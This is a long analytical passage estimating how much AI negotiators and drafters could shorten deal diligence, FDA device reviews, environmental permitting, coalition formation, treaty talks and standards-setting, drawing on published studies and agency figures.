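A buyer can also sign without due diligence. On 14 April 2022, Elon Musk announced an offer of $54.20 a share for Twitter, or about $44 billion. A week later, according to the law firm Kramer Levin, he dropped due diligence as a condition of the offer. On 24 April his lawyers sent a draft agreement and the two sides negotiated through the night, according to Twitter's later complaint, which HackerNoon reprinted. They signed on 25 April.

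Technology shares started to fall almost immediately. According to Delaware Lawyer (2022), a legal magazine, Musk tweeted on 13 May that the deal was "on hold", and his lawyers and Twitter exchanged angry letters about spam accounts. On 8 July he declared the agreement terminated. Twitter sued a few days later and asked for a four-day trial in September. Fortune (2022) noted that even complex business cases in Delaware often reach trial in six or seven months, while courts in some other states take years. In October, shortly before the trial, Musk agreed to close on the April terms, according to a letter from the Delaware Court of Chancery. He took over the company on 27 October.

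In court papers posted on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Twitter argued that Musk "forwent all due diligence" and that the agreement didn't mention spam accounts. Musk argued in his own filing that, instead of long checks before signing, he had bargained for promises about Twitter's condition and broad rights to information, and so had postponed gathering evidence until after the decision.

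Musk's purchase of Twitter took 196 days from offer to closing, six more than the average for the short-diligence group. Musk and Twitter signed the agreement eleven days after the offer, but the deal took another 185 days to close. Some of that time would have passed anyway, because Twitter's shareholders had to vote.

Diligence might not have changed Musk's mind about spam, since he already knew Twitter had bots, according to his own filing. The time it took would have helped him more than the facts it uncovered. If he had spent 135 days in private talks, the average for deals with one bidder, he would have seen the market fall before he committed and could have offered less or made no offer. Instead, he bore the loss and Twitter's shareholders received the full price.

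### Deciding first and checking later

Musk's protection was a warranty, a seller's promise that certain facts are true. If they are not, the buyer can claim money or sometimes withdraw. The various ways to put off the checking place the risk on different people.

| Arrangement | What the parties put off | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Checking the seller's statements | The seller, if the buyer can prove a breach and the seller can pay |
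| Warranty insurance | Checking the seller's statements | The insurer, except for whatever the policy excludes |
| Escrow, where a third party holds part of the price | Waiting for a test result | The seller up to the sum held, the buyer beyond it |
| Staged payment | Seeing how the business performs | Partly the seller, who depends on how the buyer runs it |
| Conditional approval | A trial that would settle whether a drug works | Patients, and whoever pays for the drug |

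A warranty can also reveal information the buyer would otherwise have to wait for. Suppose cleaning up contaminated soil would cost $3 million. A landowner whose field has only held cows might put the risk at 1%, so promising to pay for any clean-up would cost her about $30,000 on average. A landowner who remembers a leaking fuel tank under the barn would expect to pay nearly the full $3 million and will refuse to sign. The company learns a good deal from the answer that same afternoon, whereas in the bargaining models an honest party often had to wait months to prove its honesty. An AI negotiator that knew dozens of such clauses and could price them overnight would be very useful.

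The company still has to test the soil before it builds, so signing early helps only if the company can do something useful in the meantime, such as ordering machinery or applying for the grid connection.

Takeover insurers usually read the buyer's diligence reports and refuse to cover problems the buyer knew about or areas it never examined. A buyer who skips checks to save time may therefore have no cover for the problems those checks would have found. Problems that surface after signing are not rare, since AIG, a large takeover insurer, has reported claims on roughly one policy in five.

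Staged payments have a poor record for sellers. SRS Acquiom, which represents sellers after takeovers, found in 2023 that sellers outside the drug industry had collected about 21 cents of each dollar they could have earned from later performance. Either the businesses did worse than their owners had forecast, in which case staged payments protected the buyers, or the buyers ran the businesses in ways that missed the targets. Sellers who know these figures will ask for more money up front, and the bargaining may take longer.

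Drug regulators have long experience of making decisions before the evidence is complete. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, on condition that the company later runs a trial to confirm the benefit. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 such approvals of cancer drugs in a 2024 study in *JAMA*. More than five years after approval, later trials had shown a clinical benefit for 20, and the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval.

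Accelerated approval got effective drugs to patients years sooner, but other patients took drugs that might not have been helping them, and wrong approvals were slow to undo. The FDA gave accelerated approval in 2011 to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the agency didn't withdraw the approval until 2023. A company already selling a drug has little reason to hurry the confirmatory trial, and an AI that argued well for early approval could later argue just as well for keeping it.

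### Whether much of it is ritual

Some people who work on deals suspect that much due diligence is for show. Advisers bill for it, and directors want a thick report on file in case shareholders sue. If they are right, a persuader who talked both sides into dropping that part could save months without harming anyone.

The best evidence that due diligence is more than a ritual is that it takes longer when there is more to learn. Castaner, Desyllas and Marsili (2023) found that diligence after the announcement of a deal lasted longer when the two firms' patents were in distant fields, and also linked longer diligence to pending patent applications. A ritual would presumably take about as long whatever the target owned. *Due Diligence Failure as a Signal Detection Problem* adds that what buyers learn is new and usually negative, but unreliable enough that they can abandon a good deal or persist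 with a bad one.

It is harder to establish whether less checking leads to worse deals. Wangerin (2019), in *M&A Due Diligence, Post-Acquisition Performance, and Financial Reporting for Business Combinations*, measured diligence by the time taken to negotiate and complete a takeover. Buyers who did less of it were less profitable afterwards and more likely to write down the value of the acquisition. But he also found less diligence where managers' interests diverged from shareholders', and such managers might have bought badly even with more time.

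It also seems possible to spend too long on due diligence. Hennig, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive vs. Speed*, studied 501 takeovers by large American companies and found that buyers' share returns were highest at a moderate speed, which depended on how complex and changeable the industry was. In the Bayes study, the medium group beat its industry by 4% from three months before the announcement to a year after completion, while the long group fell 3% behind. The figure for the short group is uncertain, because the report gives plus 2% and Bayes Business School's own summary gives minus 2%. Thompson and Kim (2020), in *Information asymmetry, time until deal completion and post-M&A performance*, found that deals that closed quickly did better when the target was hard to assess from outside. If checking mattered most for such targets, one would expect the opposite, unless the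 good deals closed quickly because they raised fewer questions.

A 429-day diligence probably includes a lot of time that the parties could cut without harm. But some of those deals will have taken that long because the company had problems, and an AI can't make a troubled company simple. The case for cutting 139 days to 49 is weaker, because the deals with short diligence had higher premiums and closed more slowly.

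People who call diligence a ritual may also be generalising from deals that went through. Liu and Officer studied only completed takeovers, and the price rose between the first private offer and the announcement in 75% of them and fell in 8%. Their sample excludes deals that collapsed when someone read the accounts. Suppose a company checks twenty targets at a cost of $2 million each and finds nothing wrong with nineteen. The people who checked those nineteen will say they wasted their time. But if the twentieth check prevents a $100 million loss, the $40 million spent on all twenty was worthwhile, and nobody could have known in advance which checks to skip.

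## Approvals: time spent by the applicant and time spent by the agency

After a company has gathered its evidence, it often has to submit it to a public agency for approval. Whenever a reviewer sends questions, the agency stops work until the company answers. Applicant-side time is the number of days the application is with the company, and decider-side time is the number of days it is with the agency. A company with a superhuman negotiator could prepare better answers in less time, but this would directly shorten only applicant-side time. Decider-side time gets shorter only if better applications make reviewers finish sooner, and the records of one large agency suggest that they seldom do.

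### Two clocks for one device

The FDA, which approves medical devices as well as drugs, measures both the applicant's time and its own because device makers pay it fees in return for review deadlines. The deadlines count only the days when the FDA has the application. If a reviewer finds serious gaps, the FDA sends the company a letter and stops counting days until the company answers. The FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) gives averages for both. The table covers applications from fiscal year 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024), nearly all of which now have a decision.

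| Type of application | FDA days | Company days | Total | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk devices, without an outside expert panel | 171 | 149 | 320 | 47% |
| New kinds of lower-risk device | 121 | 126 | 248 | 51% |
| Diagnostic tests similar to ones already on sale | 75 | 82 | 157 | 52% |
| Radiology devices similar to ones already on sale | 75 | 67 | 142 | 47% |

If companies had answered every question on the day it arrived, reviews of the high-risk devices would have taken 171 days instead of 320, which is 1.9 times as fast. No applicant can do better than that unless the FDA also speeds up.

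Most companies could not get close to that, because they often have to run another test before they can answer. If a company spent half of its 149 days testing and half writing, an AI that wrote instantly would cut the total to about 246 days, making the process 1.3 times as fast. A good persuader could sometimes do better by showing that the test is unnecessary. Suppose the FDA asks for a durability test that takes three months, and the company can show that an earlier test of the same part already provides the evidence. The reviewer can check this in an afternoon, so she has little reason to distrust the argument, and the company saves three months.

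The company days also include applications that nobody was working on. Of the 72 applications for new kinds of lower-risk device, the FDA deleted 12, which it does when a company fails to reply. Companies normally have 180 days to answer, and the slowest fifth used at least 181. If the 12 deleted applications each used 181 days, the other 60 averaged about 115 company days, compared with 126 for all 72. Some of the other companies may have been short of money or busy with another product.

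### Decisions on day 180

The FDA aims to decide on 90% of high-risk devices within 180 FDA days, which exclude time spent waiting for the applicant. In fiscal 2024, 60% of the decisions came on day 178 or later. The FDA aims to give its first substantive response within 90 days, and took 89 on average. A company that replied within an hour would still have waited for most of the remaining 90 days.

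Even applications that raise no serious questions seem to get their answer just before the deadline, like the others. At least a fifth of the applications for high-risk devices submitted in fiscal 2023 spent no days with the company, so the FDA never had to stop its clock. But only about a fifth of all that year's applications had a decision within 179 days, counting both the FDA's time and the company's.

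This could mean that reviewers have many files and work on whichever is due next. In that case the review might take a few weeks, and the file spends the rest of the time waiting. It could also mean that the review takes about six months of work and that whoever set the deadline knew this. The figures record only when the FDA finished, so we can't tell from them which is true. Simpler applications sometimes finish early. A fifth of the diagnostic tests had a decision within 54 FDA days, although the deadline is 90.

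The total time an application takes is easy to confuse with the time the agency spends on it. *Study Shows Extended FDA Clearance Time for Medical Devices* (In Compliance Magazine) cites an article that put the average review of devices similar to existing ones at 140 to 175 days and reported that 70 to 80% missed the 90-day target. The FDA's figures show that it took no more than 90 FDA days on each of the 422 radiology applications it decided in fiscal 2024. The target covers only the FDA's days, but the article seems to have counted the applicants' days too. The FDA and the companies also share a target for total time on these applications. The FDA's performance report to September 2025 shows that it had met 14 review goals for fiscal 2024, but that it and the companies had missed the shared target.

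The company's part has also varied more over the years. When the FDA compares each year at the same stage of completion, the company's part for new kinds of lower-risk device averaged 61 days in fiscal 2014, 197 in fiscal 2021, during the pandemic, and 118 in fiscal 2024. The FDA's part went from 138 to 172 to 121 days in the same years. So the company's part probably has more room to shrink, although these figures don't show why it grew.

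Both counts begin only when the application arrives. NuScale, an American company that designs small nuclear reactors, began talking to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2008 and filed its design at the end of 2016. The regulator's staff finished their safety review in August 2020. The work before the review took about eight years, and the review took about three and a half. NuScale spent much of those eight years on engineering and finding investors. An AI that could draft the application in a week would have shortened only the writing.

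### Environmental reviews, where nobody recorded the split

Before an American federal agency approves a large project, such as a mine or a transmission line, it may have to write an environmental impact statement, a long report on what the project would do to its surroundings. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) measured the time from the official announcement that the agency would write a statement to the final version. The median was 3.2 years for statements finished between 2010 and 2018, 2.8 years for those finished between 2019 and 2024, and 2.2 years for those finished in 2024 alone.

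The Council did not divide this time between agencies and applicants. It explains that agencies have not consistently recorded when work on a statement stopped, and that a pause may be due to the agency, the applicant, Congress or another government body. The record would look the same whether a project spent a year waiting for the applicant to redraw its route or a year waiting for an official to work on it. Nobody can therefore calculate how much time a better applicant would save, although this is possible for medical devices.

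Much of the variation is between projects. Of 1,903 statements, agencies finished 118 within a year, and 15 took between 13 and 14 years. The Council did not try to identify why the slow ones took so long.

One part of the wait does look open to persuasion. After the final statement, the agency still has to sign its decision, and the Council's rules required it to wait at least 30 days. The median gap was 2.8 months, so nearly two months passed after the required wait was over, with the environmental analysis already complete. The Council takes this as a sign that something other than its own rules delays the decision. Perhaps an official was unsure or had other things to sign. A persuader who removed the whole delay would save about two months on a process that had already taken a median of 34 months.

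The fall from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024 is much larger than that, and AI can't explain much of it, since agencies began most of those reviews before capable language models existed. The Council points to changes in law and regulation and to government spending on permitting. Since 2023, the law has set a two-year deadline for these statements, though it could have applied from the start to only a few of those in the data. Some of the fall may also reflect which projects happened to finish in each year. The Council says that measuring the effect of the reforms will take more time or better statistics that include unfinished reviews.

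### Fifteen percent of the drafting, or half of the review

AI seems well suited to writing these statements, because a drafter has to read hundreds of pages of technical reports and turn them into sections with a fixed structure. *DraftNEPABench*, by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, tested this on 102 drafting tasks from published statements. NEPA is the National Environmental Policy Act, the law that requires the statements. Nineteen specialists who had drafted such statements wrote the instructions and marking criteria. The researchers then gave each task to three AI coding agents, along with the documents the original drafters had used.

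The agents took 8 to 14 minutes per task on average. The specialists marked the drafts themselves on 25 of the tasks. Claude Code scored highest, with 4.1 out of 5, where 4 means mostly correct with small omissions. The other two agents scored 3.2 and 3.4. The drafts were clearly written, but their main weakness was factual accuracy. Some drafts from one agent needed so much correction that a specialist would have been quicker starting from scratch.

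OpenAI (2026), which took part in the research, reports that the 19 specialists found the agents could save 1 to 5 hours per subsection, or up to roughly 15% of drafting time. This seems to be the specialists' judgement of what is possible, not the result of a timed trial. If 5 hours is 15%, drafting a subsection takes about 33 hours. The AI therefore produces a draft more than a hundred times faster than a person, but the person saves at most about a seventh of her time. She presumably spends the rest checking and correcting the draft and doing the parts the agent can't do.

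Suppose a statement has 60 subsections and AI saves 5 hours on each. That is 300 hours, or about a week and a half for a team of five, while the median review took 34 months. The agents in the study used models from 2025, and Acharya and colleagues note that the companies have since released better ones. But by Amdahl's law, even a perfect drafter could save only the time spent drafting. If drafting takes a third of the 34 months and nothing else can run alongside it, removing it leaves almost 23 months.

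Some claims about AI in permitting are much larger. OpenAI expects the average time to approval for federally reviewed projects to fall "from months to weeks". PermitAI, a set of AI tools that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is building for the Department of Energy, is often said to cut review time in half. That claim seems to come from the laboratory's own figures. In its slides, *PermitAI*, the laboratory promises efficiency gains of "up to 50%" for the specialists who work on reviews. A later page specifies a gain of around 50% in searching old environmental documents, according to feedback from people who tested the search tool. The laboratory doesn't claim that any review finished in half the time. If a specialist spends a tenth of a 40-hour week searching old documents, halving that saves two hours.

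The same slides repeat the 15% figure for drafting and report an average time saving of 94% for a tool that sorts public comments. All three numbers could be right, since they describe different tasks, but none measures the time between the announcement and the final statement.

### AI on the agency's side of the desk

In June 2025, the FDA gave its staff Elsa, an AI assistant that can summarise reports and compare documents. The agency's announcement quoted a reviewer who said that AI let him do in minutes what used to take three days. Three days is less than 2% of the 171 days that the FDA spent on an average high-risk device, but a reviewer may have ten such tasks in each file, so the saving could in principle be a month.

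So far, the elapsed time has not fallen. For high-risk devices, the average was 169 FDA days in fiscal 2023, 171 in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025, and FDA staff had Elsa when they made most of the fiscal 2025 decisions. Over the same years, the average rose from 72 to 75 to 78 days for radiology devices and stayed at about 75 for diagnostic tests. This is weak evidence against Elsa, because the FDA also cut its staff in 2025. An article in In Compliance Magazine attributes long reviews to those cuts, and reviews might have been even longer without Elsa. But the averages fit the pattern of decisions just before the deadline. If a reviewer saves a month on one file and uses it on another, both can still finish on day 180.

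The newest figures make the process look much faster than it is, because they include only the applications that were decided quickly. High-risk devices submitted in fiscal 2026 took 181 days in total, compared with 320 two years earlier, but by the end of June 2026 the FDA had decided only 6 of the 55 such applications it had accepted.

Applicants' time shows no clear trend either. For high-risk devices from fiscal 2025, company days averaged 67, down from 149, with 13 of 86 applications still open. Even if each of those 13 spends 360 days with the company, the average will be about 111, still well below 149, so these companies seem to have answered faster. For new kinds of lower-risk device, though, company days rose from 126 to 146 over the same period, with 12 of 62 applications still open. If companies' use of AI had made a large difference, company days would probably have fallen in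 both groups.

Companies got better at sending complete applications. In fiscal 2023, the FDA turned away 13.9% of applications for diagnostic tests at the first check because something was missing. In fiscal 2024, it turned away 5.3%. A new electronic form seems to explain the drop. The FDA began requiring it for these applications in October 2023, and it shows every applicant what they have left out. AI drafting might also have helped, but the form is a simpler explanation.

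Permitting agencies are taking similar steps. *White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the federal government announced about $14 million in June 2026 for AI tools at three agencies. The Army Corps of Engineers, which handles many permits for building in water and wetlands, expects to save more than 42,000 staff hours a year, the work of 21 people. The Coast Guard wants to stop copying details by hand from bridge permit applications. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which funds broadband networks, hopes to cut 3 to 60 days from its environmental assessments, a shorter kind of review.

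The Department of Transportation's environmental assessments take 9.6 months on average, according to the Council on Environmental Quality. If the broadband agency's assessments take about as long, 3 to 60 days would be 1% to 21% of that time. These are all forecasts by agencies that were asking for money or had just received it. The official in charge of the funding said that the tools replace routine work, not the staff's review, and that some of the changes, such as digital forms, had been possible for a decade.

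Nuclear licensing has attracted a similar effort, mostly on the applicants' side. In July 2025, Microsoft and the Idaho National Laboratory announced a tool that assembles the engineering and safety reports a reactor company has to file. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also become faster. In December 2025, it finished its safety review of a TerraPower-designed reactor in Wyoming, about a year and a half after accepting the application. It had planned for 27 months. An executive order in May 2025 had directed it to decide on new reactors within 18 months, so it is hard to credit software with the faster review.

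### Nine files a month, or eleven

When AI makes applications easier to write, people may submit more of them to the same reviewers. Suppose a planning officer can clear an average of ten files a month. If arrivals and review times are purely random, as a standard queueing model assumes, the average file spends 1/(10 − a) months in the office, where a is the average number arriving each month.

| Files arriving per month | Average number in the office | Average time in the office |
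|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 6 days |
| 8 | 4 | 2 weeks |
| 9 | 9 | 1 month |
| 9.5 | 19 | 2 months |
| 11 | Grows by about one a month | Grows without limit |

When nine files arrive each month, the officer has a short queue. When eleven arrive, she falls behind by one file a month. If she starts with no backlog, a file that arrives after one year will wait about five weeks, and one that arrives after five years will wait about six months.

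An increase from 9 to 9.5 files a month is only about 6%, but it doubles the time each file spends in the office, from one month to two. Suppose AI saves its users three weeks of writing, but the officer receives one extra file every two months. The users then get their decisions about a week later than before, and applicants who wrote a good application by hand get theirs a month later.

If AI helps the officer clear 11.5 files a month instead of 10, a gain of 15%, and she still receives nine, the average time a file spends in the office falls from a month to 12 days. A small saving in her work can shorten the wait far more than the same saving on the applicant's side. This is the best argument for tools such as the Army Corps', even if they only remove copying. The argument holds only where files wait because staff are busy.

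If a reviewer receives eleven files a month and can clear 11.5, a file takes two months on average, twice as long as before anybody had AI. Whether approvals get faster depends on whether reviewers' output grows more quickly than applicants'. Applicants have an advantage because they can send drafts that nobody has checked, while reviewers are responsible for what they approve.

### Who sends more

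Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *CommentNEPA* (2025) describes environmental reviews that already receive tens of thousands of letters, and notes that the public's use of generative AI is increasing the volume. It reports that specialists take about five minutes to separate and sort each comment. At that rate, ten thousand comments would take about 830 hours, and the 94% time saving the laboratory reports would cut that to 50. But if AI also increased the number of comments tenfold, sorting them would take 500 hours, which would cancel most of the saving.

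Sorting the letters is also easier than answering the substantive points in them, which the agency has to do next. A thousand copies of one letter raise the same points as a single copy, but AI can write a thousand different letters, each with its own argument about noise or groundwater, and someone has to find out which arguments are new.

Something similar is happening to planning applications in Britain. A service called Objector, which a couple in Kent set up after their own planning dispute, scans an application for grounds to object and writes the letter. English councils have to weigh the relevant planning issues that objectors raise, but the number of letters matters little. A neighbour who would once have written only that she opposed the plan can now send five objections, each citing a local policy. If an officer needs an hour to answer each objection, ten such neighbours create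 more than a week's work. Some of the objections will be right, and the council should want to hear them. Nobody seems to have measured how much time such objections add to an application.

Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, has limited each lead researcher to six grant applications a year. The NIH explained that AI tools could let people submit very large numbers of applications, and that one applicant had submitted more than 40 in a single round. It also said that few researchers submitted more than six a year. The cap therefore removes the extreme cases, but it would not stop the total from doubling if every researcher went from two applications to four.

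By contrast, the FDA has not received a flood of applications for high-risk or radiology devices, although most companies could have used AI to write them. It received 69 applications for high-risk devices in fiscal 2024, 88 in fiscal 2025 and 63 in the first nine months of fiscal 2026 (a rate of 84 a year). For radiology devices, the numbers were 461, 506 and 372 (a rate of 496 a year). Writing was most of the work in an objection letter, but it was never what kept people from applying for approval of a high-risk device. That application needs a working device and usually a clinical trial, and the standard fee is more than half a million dollars.

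The factory's permit is closer to the medical device in this respect. The company won't apply for fifty plots just because the forms have become easy to fill in. But it has to wait in the same queue as people whose requests take less effort to make, and the officer who reads its file also reads the objections to it. She could charge more for applications, limit how many each person may send, or let software decide which ones to read first. Each would protect her time, but the last would also let a company with a very persuasive AI try to persuade the software.

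## Records of how long coalitions, treaties and standards take

Treaties, governing coalitions and technical standards can take anywhere from a few days to more than ten years to agree. Each needs the consent of several parties, none of whom can order the others to agree, and the negotiators often have to win approval from their own side afterwards.

### Twenty-seven signatures

Suppose 27 governments, the number in the European Union, must all agree on a text, and each independently has a 95% chance of being ready to sign at a given meeting. Two such governments would both be ready about 90% of the time, but all 27 would be ready only about 25% of the time (0.95^27 ≈ 0.25). If they meet every quarter and their readiness at each meeting doesn't depend on earlier ones, they need four meetings on average, so they sign an average of nine months after the first.

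If each government has a 0.99 probability of being ready, all 27 are ready 76% of the time, and on average they sign about a month after the first meeting. A persuader who raised each government's probability to that level by adding four points, much less than the 14-point effect in the laboratory, would therefore get the agreement signed about eight months sooner.

But governments, like the members of the nine-member board, don't start afresh at every meeting. It is more realistic to give each government a preparation time and wait for the slowest. If preparation takes two months on average and varies at random (with an exponential distribution), n governments take

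2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) months.

The wait is two months for one government, three for two and 7.8 for all 27. An AI that halved every government's preparation time would cut the wait for all 27 to 3.9 months. If any 15 of the 27 could decide, the wait would fall to 1.6 months without anyone working faster. Many EU decisions already need only 15 member states, provided 65% of the EU's population lives in them.

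### The last to sign

The calculation assumes that governments ignore one another. Suppose the agreement is worth 10 to each of the 27 governments and fails unless all of them sign. Once 26 have signed, they stand to lose 260 together if the last one refuses, so they would rather give it an extra 100 than let the agreement fail. The last signer then gets 110, and every government that foresees this would like to sign last. A government that is ready to sign therefore has a reason to say it isn't, and each government's superhuman adviser might recommend doing so.

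In October 2016, the EU was about to sign a trade agreement with Canada. Belgium needed the consent of its regions to sign, and the parliament of Wallonia, a region of about 3.6 million people, refused. After two weeks of talks, Wallonia agreed in return for assurances that included a promise to ask the EU's highest court whether the planned investment tribunals were legal. The EU and Canada signed the agreement three days late. A hold-out may cause very little delay when everyone else wants to finish and a concession is easy to make.

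A mediator could discourage holding out by collecting the answers in confidence and announcing them only when all 27 governments had said yes, so that none would know it was last. It also helps that small countries often wait to see what Germany or France will do. If 26 governments followed one, all 27 would be ready 95% of the time.

### Why lasting agreements take longer to reach

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that governments bargain harder over agreements they expect to last. In his model, two states first choose between two possible deals, and each prefers a different one. Either deal is better for both than none. Each state holds out until one gives in, and after that they carry out the deal, with some temptation to cheat. If they don't settle at once, the expected delay is

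T = (x − y) / (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)))

Here x − y is how much more a state gets each year from the deal it prefers, c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without an agreement, and r is the discount rate. In Fearon's example, x − y is 1, each state loses 5 a year and r is 10%. The expected delay is then one year, and the two states agree within a year 63% of the time. These figures are for the model's slowest equilibrium.

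| Change to the example | Expected delay |
|---|---|
| None | 1 year |
| Each state loses 10 a year without an agreement | 6 months |
| The gap between the deals is half as large | About 6 months |
| The discount rate is 5% | 2 years |
| The discount rate is 2% | 5 years |

In Fearon's model, an AI would halve the delay if it convinced both governments that going without an agreement was twice as harmful as they thought. A compromise that halved the gap between them would have roughly the same effect. But if the AI persuaded them to care more about the long term, they would take longer to agree, because the better deal would be worth more to them and a year of waiting would matter less. The model also predicts faster agreement when the benefits will soon run out. For example, central banks that want to steady a currency this month have less reason to hold out than governments writing trade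 rules for the foreseeable future.

The model also implies that states don't bargain seriously over promises nobody could check. They may sign something vague or not negotiate at all. If AI made it easier to monitor compliance, for example by reading satellite images, governments might start serious negotiations on subjects they now avoid, and those could take years.

Fearon acknowledges that allowing only two deals is probably the most restrictive assumption in his models. If the parties can split the difference, they agree at once when they are well informed, as in Rubinstein's game, but with private information the result can go either way. For lack of space, he offered only a preliminary test against the records.

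### Forming a government

When no party wins a majority in an election, several parties usually have to agree on a programme and on who gets which ministry. *Pre-electoral coalitions, familiarity, and delays in government formation* covers 17 West European democracies from 1945 to 2019. Forming a government took about a month on average between the early 1970s and the mid-1990s, and about two months between the late 1990s and the late 2010s. Greece, France and the United Kingdom normally formed one within a week, while Belgium and the Netherlands averaged about three months. Fewer than 5% of governments took longer than three months to form.

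The longest cases far exceed these averages. Belgium took 541 days to form a government after its 2010 election, and the Netherlands took 299 after its 2021 election. More recently, Belgium took 239 days after its June 2024 election. The Netherlands took 223 days after its 2023 election and 117 after its October 2025 election, when three parties settled for a minority government. The Brussels region, where a government needs a majority among both French-speaking and Dutch-speaking members of parliament, took more than 600 days after its 2024 election.

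Researchers explain the delays in three ways, and a better negotiator would help with some more than others. First, the parties may not know what the others would accept, and they use the early rounds to find out. An AI that had read every manifesto and every vote could shorten this. Second, the choice may be complex. Ten parties can form 1,023 combinations, but software can compare them all in an afternoon. Third, a party may understand an offer but doubt that its partner will keep the promise once in office, and a more eloquent partner would do little to remove that doubt.

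The statistical evidence mostly concerns conditions that no negotiator can change. Coalition talks take longer right after an election than between elections. *Bargaining Delays in the Government Formation Process*, Sona Golder's 2010 study of 16 West European countries between 1944 and 1998, found that they also take longer when parliament has many parties and they are far apart ideologically. These two conditions may cause delay by making bargaining more complex, but Lanny Martin and Georg Vanberg argued in 2003 that they could equally measure uncertainty, since a few similar parties have less to learn about one another. If they are right, an AI that was good at finding out what each party wants could save more time than the complexity explanation suggests.

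Promises to voters can also cause delay. Sweden's centre-right parties went into the 2018 election as an alliance, won too few seats to govern alone, and then had to decide whether to break up. Forming a government took 134 days. Researchers interviewed 37 people close to the talks, including the party leaders, because their statistical model explained only part of the delay. They concluded that an alliance that fails to win a majority can slow the forming of a government, and that talks between parties that have never worked together sometimes collapse. An AI might help a leader explain a change of course to her voters, but she would still have to expect to lose some of them.

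After an election, Belgium and the Netherlands appoint an experienced politician or official as a mediator to sound out the parties and suggest coalitions. Talks in both countries are still among the slowest in Europe, so to speed them up, an AI mediator would have to do something that human mediators can't.

### Trade agreements

Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, found that 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009 took an average of 28 months to negotiate. They used newspapers and press releases to measure the time from the day governments announced the talks to the day they reached a deal. The sample includes only signed agreements, so it leaves out failed talks, some of which may have lasted much longer.

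Their estimates imply that doubling the number of countries lowers the chance of finishing in any given month by about 36%, and that including countries from different regions halves it. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner. Neither the partners' existing trade with each other nor their population made a measurable difference. This doesn't fit well with the idea that governments finish quickly when they have the most to gain, though existing trade is only a rough measure of what an agreement would add.

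Moser and Rose also list the rounds of worldwide trade talks, first under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and later under the World Trade Organization.

| Round | Participants | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 1947 | 23 | 6 months |
| Annecy, 1949 | 13 | 4 months |
| Torquay, 1950–51 | 38 | 7 months |
| Geneva, 1955–56 | 26 | 16 months |
| Dillon, 1960–62 | 26 | 22 months |
| Kennedy, 1964–67 | 62 | 37 months |
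| Tokyo, 1973–79 | 102 | 74 months |
| Uruguay, 1986–94 | 123 | 91 months |
| Doha, from 2001 | 153 | Unfinished after 123 months |

They conclude that the rounds grew longer as the number of participants rose. The early rounds don't quite fit this pattern, since 38 countries needed seven months at Torquay and 26 countries needed 22 months a decade later. The subjects changed too. The first rounds dealt mainly with tariffs, which are numbers that two countries can trade off against each other, while the Uruguay Round also covered services, farm subsidies and patents. An AI might help most with this wider range of subjects, because it could work out overnight how a change in one chapter would affect all the others.

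### Plastic

In March 2022, 175 countries decided to write a treaty on plastic pollution by the end of 2024. They missed the deadline at a meeting in Busan, South Korea. In August 2025, delegates from more than 180 countries talked for ten days in Geneva and again left without a treaty. The governments still had no agreed text in February 2026, almost four years after the decision, when they next met for one day to elect a new chair.

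Countries negotiating the plastics treaty disagree mainly about whether it should limit the production of new plastic. At the Busan talks, about 100 countries supported limits. Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers want the treaty to deal with waste instead. They understand the argument for limits, but they also know that limits would reduce their sales for decades. In Fearon's model, long-lasting stakes like these prolong bargaining.

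The governments have been working by consensus, which makes this worse. In Paris in 2023, they spent about two days of a five-day session arguing over whether they could vote if consensus failed, and they did not settle the question. A persuader who wanted to save time by changing the procedure would first have to win over the countries that benefit from it. The supporters of limits could instead write their own treaty, which would probably be faster but would not bind the largest oil producers.

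During the Geneva talks, the draft grew to include nearly 1,500 passages in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Many of these are probably minor, and software with access to every delegation's earlier statements could propose wording for them overnight. Suppose this settled all but ten. Delegates would save many hours of drafting, but if those ten included the limits on production, the treaty would still have to wait for agreement on them.

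### Internet standards

Technical standards let products from different companies work together. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) studies the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose volunteers write many of the rules the internet runs on. Its working groups decide by "rough consensus", which means the chair judges whether well over half of the active participants support a proposal, so one company can't veto it.

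Simcoe followed 2,601 proposals submitted between 1993 and 2003. Those that became standards took 774 days on average. Documents that the same groups published through the same process, but not as official standards, took 595 days. He used these as a comparison group because companies have little reason to fight over a document that nobody has to follow.

Over those years, the internet changed from an academic network into a business, and the private sector's share of participants rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% in 2001. Simcoe measured this share for each working group with a "suit-to-beard" ratio. Each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with the other documents, so the typical increase of 30 points added about eight months.

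His model, which builds on Merlo and Wilson's, explains why. Some waiting is worthwhile because the technology is still improving, but committee members wait too long when each has a financial stake in its own design and they can't easily compensate one another. Standards bodies often discourage cash payments, partly because they fear breaking competition law, so members have to offer technical compromises or cheap patent licences. A superhuman negotiator could find more of these. Proposals by academics and non-profit groups took three to six months longer than others, perhaps because their authors had less to offer in return or were less willing to compromise.

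The comparison suggests a limit to what better bargaining could achieve. If conflict caused the whole difference between 774 and 595 days, removing it would make the process 1.3 times as fast, but some of the difference probably arose because the slower standards were harder to write. The other 595 days went on drafting, comments, revisions and review, when nobody had much to gain. A persuader could hardly shorten that work, although a fast drafter might.

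### Winning over the people at home

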